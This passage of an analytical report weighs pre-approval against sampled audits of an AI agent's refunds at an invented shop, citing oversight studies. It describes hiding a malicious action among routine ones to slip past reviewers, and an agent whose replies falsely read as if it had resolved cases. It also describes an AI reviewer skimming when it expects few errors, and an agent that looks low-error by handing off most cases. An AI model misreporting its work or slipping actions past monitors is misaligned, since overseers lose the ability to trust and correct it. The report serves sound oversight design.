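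A tired reviewer is also easier to exploit. In the simulation, when the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time. Abusive customers could similarly send false claims late in the day or during a sale. The shop can make this harder by shuffling the queue and limiting how many refunds each person reviews in a shift.

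### Reviewing a case after it has gone wrong

An auditor can see everything the agent did, including how the case ended. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether seeing this full record helps AI models correct an agent's mistakes. They built a simulated retailer in which agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed.

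In one version of the test, a model read the whole failed run and chose one action to replace. The researchers restored the simulation to that point, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They compared the agent's success rate with its rate when it repeated its original action, to account for reruns that succeeded by chance. In the other version, the model supervised the run live, saw each refund, cancellation or other irreversible action before it happened, and could replace one of them.

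GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agents' success rate by 45 percentage points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but by only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. When supervising live, it usually made the agent read another document early on, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better live.

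This only weakly supports auditing. The models that reviewed failures afterwards knew that something had gone wrong, while live supervisors also saw runs that would succeed. An auditor at the shop who opens a random refund has no such hint, and 98% of refunds contain no one-off error. The test is closer to the next stage of an audit, when somebody has found a wrong refund and needs to work out why the agent paid it.

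People reviewing finished work can miss many errors when nothing points to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes returned faulty code. Participants readily noticed the fault when a test visibly failed. When nothing signalled a problem, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. Wrong refunds also rarely show a visible sign of error.

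Detailed records alone don't solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps and felt overwhelmed by long ones. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The shop's auditors would do better if they were asked specific questions, such as whether the order has an earlier refund and whether a restocking fee applies, than if they were told to look through the file.

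### AI judges that screen every refund

Human sampling may still be needed even if an AI model checks all 1,000 refunds a day. Mohammadi's step-checking model reliably found planted faults such as a skipped eligibility check, but it missed most invented promises. Taking a majority vote of three attempts tripled the cost and didn't help, because the model usually missed the same cases each time.

The choice of model matters a great deal. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of 400 refunds, including all 100 correct ones. A shop that tested it only on wrong refunds would have measured a 99% catch rate and concluded that the model was excellent.

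Planted faults may also be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves. When Mohammadi let an AI agent handle 60 cases on its own, a rule checker found faults in 13. The step-checking model caught only six of the 13 and flagged four of the 47 cases that the rule checker had passed. In the seven cases the model missed, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, but its reply read as though it had resolved the case.

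None of those 13 faults was an overpaid refund, so the numbers only illustrate what such a screen might do for the shop. At the same rates, it would flag about nine of the day's 20 wrong refunds and 83 correct ones. If the auditors spent their 50 daily audits on flagged refunds, they would recognise about four wrong refunds a day instead of 0.8, with no extra staff time. The other 11 wrong refunds would still go through every day, along with any systematic fault the model couldn't detect.

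People also have to act on what the screen finds. In Yan's study, a third group of 44 people saw only the actions that an AI model selected for them to check. The model showed them all seven out-of-scope actions, but they approved these 46% of the time. There can also be too many flags for people to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of these.

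AI screening is therefore a good way to choose most of the audit sample, but it can't replace the random part. If auditors check 10 random unflagged refunds a day, they will check 300 in a month. On the figures above, about 1.2% of unflagged refunds would be wrong, so the auditors could expect to find about three. The shop could use those cases to learn what the screen misses.

### Why auditors may do better, and why they may not

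The shop's auditors have 6 minutes per refund and the approvers 3. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simple model of how much extra time helps. If there is an error and it takes an average of *κ* minutes to find, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

Approvers who catch 80% of errors in 3 minutes have a *κ* of about 1.9 minutes. With 6 minutes, they would catch 96%. If auditors spend 2 of their 6 minutes piecing the file together, they would catch 88% in the remaining 4. An approver who spends only 1 minute on each refund would catch 41%.

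In the model, anybody who looks long enough finds the error. That is a reasonable assumption for an overlooked restocking fee, but not for a false claim with a convincing photograph. Auditors are better at catching false claims because they see evidence that arrives later, not because they spend more time looking.

But auditors have their own reasons to become careless. An auditor who checks 50 randomly chosen refunds a day sees one wrong refund on average, and may start to expect none. The money is already gone, so checking hastily does no obvious harm. If an auditor misses an error, probably nobody will ever find out, but a customer or colleague may notice if the auditor calls a correct refund wrong.

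Lijo tested how expecting few errors affected an AI reviewer that compared nine figures in a business brief with company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but they have the same reason to save effort.

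Skimming can even be rational, because reading a refund file can cost more than it saves on that refund. At the shop, the first minute spent on a refund costs 50 cents. Under pre-approval, with one-off errors in 2% of refunds, that minute saves an average of 2% × 41% × $40, or about 33 cents. Under an audit, it saves half as much, because the shop recovers only half the money. The main reason to read a file carefully is that it may reveal a systematic fault affecting hundreds of other refunds, but an auditor who reviews one file at a time may never see that benefit. Managers should tell auditors when one of their findings led to a look-back or a corrected rule.

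### Planted test cases

If the shop's reviewers reject eight refunds a day instead of 16, the count alone doesn't show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking. The shop can find out with a *planted test case*, a refund it already knows to be wrong and slips into a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such cases "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also recommend watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Review times are easy to collect, but faster reviews are only a warning sign, because an experienced reviewer may be both quick and accurate.

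When a shop tests a pre-approval reviewer by planting a wrong refund, the payment system has to block that refund even if the reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test for people who approve AI agents' actions at banks. Testing an auditor doesn't require blocking a payment. The shop can give the auditor a real wrong refund that a colleague has already found, with the colleague's notes removed.

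The shop should plant correct refunds too. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score, as the smaller AI model nearly did in Mohammadi's tests. It's best to pair each correct refund with a wrong one that is almost identical, for example two refunds on opened lamps where the agent deducted the restocking fee from only one.

A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If they catch 160 of 200, it narrows to between 74% and 85%. The shop should also measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately, since reviewers may catch nearly all duplicate refunds and almost no false claims. To test whether reviewers catch false claims, employees can buy a lamp through an ordinary account and report it cracked when it isn't.

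The shop can measure the approvers' catch rate in 40 days by planting five errors a day among 1,000 refunds, which gives 200 cases and costs about $300 in review time. Measuring the auditors' catch rate takes longer, because one planted error a day already doubles the number of wrong refunds they see, and at that rate 50 cases take 50 days. Planting more would be faster, but auditors who find an error every hour will check more carefully than they normally would. The shop could use this effect to keep auditors careful by planting errors permanently.

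The shop should tell reviewers that it plants test cases, but not which cases they are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that companies may use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs could start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise the measured catch rate but also deny refunds to some honest customers. Reporting results for the whole team instead of for individuals would reduce that pressure.

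The shop can also use planted cases to compare its approvers with its auditors. It could give both groups the same refunds, first with identical files and then with the warehouse's reports added to the auditors' copies. The first round would measure how much the extra 3 minutes help, and the second would measure how much it helps to wait for later evidence.

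## A worked comparison of costs

If the invented shop made only one-off errors, the cheapest policy would be to check nothing.

- **No checks.** Of 1,000 refunds a day, 2% are wrong, and 20 × $40 = $800.
- **Approval of every refund.** Reviewers cost 1,000 × $1.50 = $1,500 and miss four of the 20 wrong refunds, worth $160. The total is $1,660.
- **A 5% audit.** Auditors cost 50 × $3 = $150 and get back $16 on average, leaving $784 of errors. The total is $934.

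Approval therefore spends $1,500 to save $640, and the audit spends $150 to save $16.

### One systematic fault a month

Suppose that once a month the agent misreads a rule and starts paying 20 more wrong refunds a day. If nobody checks the refunds, the fault runs for 30 days and costs $24,000. With the 5% audit, it costs $2,600 if the auditors recognise the fault from one case, or $4,600 if they need three, as calculated earlier. The table uses the higher figure. It also assumes that approvers compare their rejections daily, so the shop corrects the agent after one day.

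| Cost over 30 days | Staff | One-off errors | Systematic fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Approve every refund | $45,000 | $4,800 | $160 | $49,960 |
| Audit 5% | $4,500 | $23,520 | $4,600 | $32,620 |

The audit now saves more than $15,000 a month compared with no checks, because it stops the fault early. A look-back could recover another $2,300. Approval still costs about $2,000 more than no checks, and if the approvers never compare their rejections, its total cost rises to $54,600.

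The audit loses $134 a day on one-off errors, so it would cover its cost even if a fault of this size occurred only once every 145 days or so. How long the fault would otherwise last matters more. If something else would have revealed a monthly fault within about 11 days, the audit would not cover its cost. If the wrong refunds were concentrated in one product, an alarm on that product's refund totals that went off on the third day would limit the loss to $2,400 without any audit.

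### When approval becomes cheaper than an audit

Let *e* be the share of refunds that are wrong and *v* the value of a refund. On one-off errors alone, the average cost per refund is:

approval = $1.50 + *ev*(1 − *d*)

audit = $3*p* + *ev*(1 − *pdr*)

Approval is cheaper when:

*ev* × *d*(1 − *pr*) > $1.50 − $3*p*

With the shop's figures, the right side is $1.35 and *d*(1 − *pr*) is 0.78, so *ev* has to exceed $1.73. That requires an error rate above about 4.3% for a $40 refund, or a refund above about $87 at an error rate of 2%.

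The break-even point is slightly higher when approval is compared with no checks at all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule that review saves money only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. At the shop, a review costs $1.50 and an error loses $40, so the error rate must fall by more than 3.75 percentage points. Because a fifth of the errors remain after review, the break-even error rate is about 4.7%. At a 2% error rate, the break-even refund is about $94.

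Under rules like this, a company reviews everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same result from a simple cost model, but only for errors that don't spread. If unreviewed errors lead to more harm, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one of its examples, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and people should review about a fifth of actions. Wrong refunds could lead to more of them if the agent treats them as precedents.

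Lijo gave AI reviewers a similar calculation, with a break-even error rate of 4.5%. In almost every review, they checked either all the figures or none, and they switched between the two near that rate. An approver at the shop who reasoned this way would see a 2% error rate, stop checking and miss the next systematic fault.

### Approving only some refunds

Refund sizes vary widely around the $40 average. Suppose 50 of the day's refunds average $230 and the other 950 average $30. Approving the 50 large ones in advance costs $75 and saves $184, so it is worthwhile even without systematic faults. Approving the 950 small ones costs $1,425 and saves $456.

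The shop can also hold refunds that software flags as suspicious. At the rates from Mohammadi's small test, a step-checking AI model would flag about 93 refunds a day, of which nine, or 10%, would be wrong. That is well above the 4.7% at which approval starts to save money. Checking the 93 would cost $139 and save about $295. If the shop also audited 5% of the rest, its monthly total would be about $27,700, compared with $32,620 for the audit alone. That total excludes the cost of running the model, which would have to stay below about 16 cents a refund for the approvals to save money.

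In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) found a similar advantage in a simulation of US food aid. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of this aid. Chohlas-Wood compared ways of choosing cases for a second check before payment. In one, a statistical model ranked cases by risk, and reviewers then searched them for errors. In another, an AI model also pointed to specific discrepancies, and reviewers checked those before searching other cases. In the 25 states where both methods got the error rate below 6%, ranking alone typically took about seven times as much review time.

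Much of that gap comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that AI can flag these errors that well. The simulated AI also couldn't find income that an applicant had never mentioned.

Reviewing cases selectively is still sound advice. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a company that can review only a limited number of cases should choose those with the largest expected saving, and stop when the next review would cost more than it saves. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* also advises states to target a subset of cases, because reviewing all of them "just isn't feasible or sustainable".

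### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one figure and leaves the others alone. The monthly totals include the systematic fault.

| Change | Error rate at which approval beats audit | Approval, per month | Audit, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | $49,960 | $32,620 |
| Approval takes 1.5 minutes | 1.9% | $27,460 | $32,620 |
| Approval takes 6 minutes | 9.1% | $94,960 | $32,620 |
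| Catch rate of 40% | 8.7% | $59,880 | $35,860 |
| Catch rate of 100% | 3.5% | $45,000 | $31,900 |
| Recovery rate of 0% | 4.2% | $49,960 | $33,100 |
| Recovery rate of 100% | 4.4% | $49,960 | $32,140 |

Of the three, review time affects the comparison most and is the only one that changes which option is cheaper. If reviewers could approve refunds in half the time and still catch 80% of errors, approval would be cheaper than the audit. The recovery rate hardly matters. Even if a look-back found every refund affected by the fault, recovering all of the money rather than none would lower the audit's monthly cost by only about $5,600.

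But reviewers who work twice as fast will probably miss more errors. According to Lijo's curve relating catch rate to review time, they would catch 55% of errors in 1.5 minutes, and approval would cost about $33,600 a month, slightly more than the audit. One-minute checks would reduce that to about $29,500. Reviewers would then miss more than half of the errors, but would still reject eight cases of the fault on its first day. Shorter checks would also improve the audit. If the files were ready to read, 300 one-minute audits a day would cost no more than 50 six-minute ones, and would bring the audit's monthly total down to almost the same amount as approval with one-minute checks. The curve probably overstates the catch rate for very short checks, because a reviewer needs some time just to open the order and read the request.

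### Published figures for time and error rates

The few published review times are longer than the shop's 3 minutes. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check only the income in a food-aid case, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At the shop's wage, 5 minutes would raise the break-even error rate to 7.5%, and 7.5 minutes would raise it to 11.5%. Signifyd's *manual fraud review* puts the average cost of manually checking an online order at $3.47, which would raise the break-even rate to about 10.6%. All three figures favour the audit, but they may be too high for the shop. Signifyd sells fraud prevention, so it benefits if manual review looks expensive, and a simple lamp refund may take less time to check than a food-aid applicant's income or a suspicious order.

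Published error rates fall on both sides of the 4.3% break-even. *CARE* reports 1.97% for its final model, 4.60% for GPT-5.4 and 9.17% for Qwen3.8-27B, the worst model tested. With only 559 simulated cases, GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. These figures overstate the rate of wrong refunds because they include other faults, but they also understate it because they count only faults that reviewers confirmed. A shop therefore can't rely on a published error rate and should measure its own with random audits.

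In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured how much accuracy improves when people make more of the decisions. They used records of about 250,000 purchases at a multinational company to build a simple simulated agent, which either took the most common next step or passed the decision to a person. Under a strict rule for involving people, 55.6% of cases finished without an error by the agent, and people made an average of 3.0 decisions per case. Under a looser rule, 45.2% of cases finished without an agent error, and people made an average of 1.9 decisions. If each decision cost $1.50, as an approval does at the shop, the strict rule would cost about $16 for each additional correct case. Pal and Bhattacharya counted a step as correct if it matched what the company had actually done, and assumed that people never made mistakes.

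### What the calculation leaves out

**Waiting.** Approval delays about 980 correct refunds a day. If one in 1,000 of those customers left over the delay, and each would have brought in $100 of future profit, the shop would lose another $98 a day. Nobody seems to have published the real figure. In a UK survey reported by CMOtech UK, 25% of shoppers said waiting up to a week for a refund was too long, and 32% said they would tell friends and family to avoid a retailer over refund delays. Guskey, Luchs and Min (2010), in *The role of refund policy and complaint response time*, found that customers were less inclined to buy again after very slow responses to complaints. Both studies measured what people said they would do, and neither measured the cost of an extra hour's wait.

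**Wrongful refusals.** If approvers wrongly rejected 1% of correct refunds, they would turn away about ten honest customers a day. Some would dispute the original charge with their bank. Merchants surveyed for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* put the average cost of resolving a dispute at $82 when the customer was abusing the process. If disputes from honest customers cost the same and two of the ten disputed the charge, the shop would lose about $160 a day, as much as it loses on the errors approvers miss. Similar mistakes are common when merchants screen orders for fraud. In the same survey, 65% of merchants put their false alarms at between 2% and 10% of orders, though the report doesn't make clear whether that means all orders or only those they suspected of fraud.

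The calculation also omits the agent's own refusals, which can make a bad agent look cheap. One experimental version of the model in *CARE* had a fault rate of only 1.88%, slightly better than the version the company chose, because it handed customers to a human straight away. It completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

**Deterrence.** Approval costs $17,340 a month more than the audit, or $578 a day. It would recover that if it stopped or discouraged about 15 more false $40 claims a day than the audit did. Published estimates of the fraudulent share of retail returns range from 2% to 9%. Fifteen claims would be three-quarters of the shop's false claims at the lowest rate and one-sixth at the highest, so deterrence alone could make approval the cheaper option. Medicare's approval rule for ambulance rides had a large enough effect to do this, but for the shop to see a similar effect,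 its reviewers would have to recognise false claims about as well as Medicare recognised ineligible patients.

The calculation treats the error rate as fixed, but it depends on who asks for a refund and how they ask. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 failed about 6.5 percentage points more often when a simulated attacker gave curt orders than when the same attacker was polite.

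Suppose a trick spreads online once a month and produces 200 wrong refunds a day instead of 20. By the time auditors have recognised three cases, the shop has paid out $19,000, and auditing costs about $47,000 in total for the month. Approval costs about $51,400, assuming reviewers catch 80% of these claims and the shop blocks the trick after a day. With two such tricks a month, approval is cheaper, at $53,000 against $66,000 for auditing. But if auditors checked sampled refunds within half a day instead of two, auditing would cost about $42,000 even with two tricks a month.
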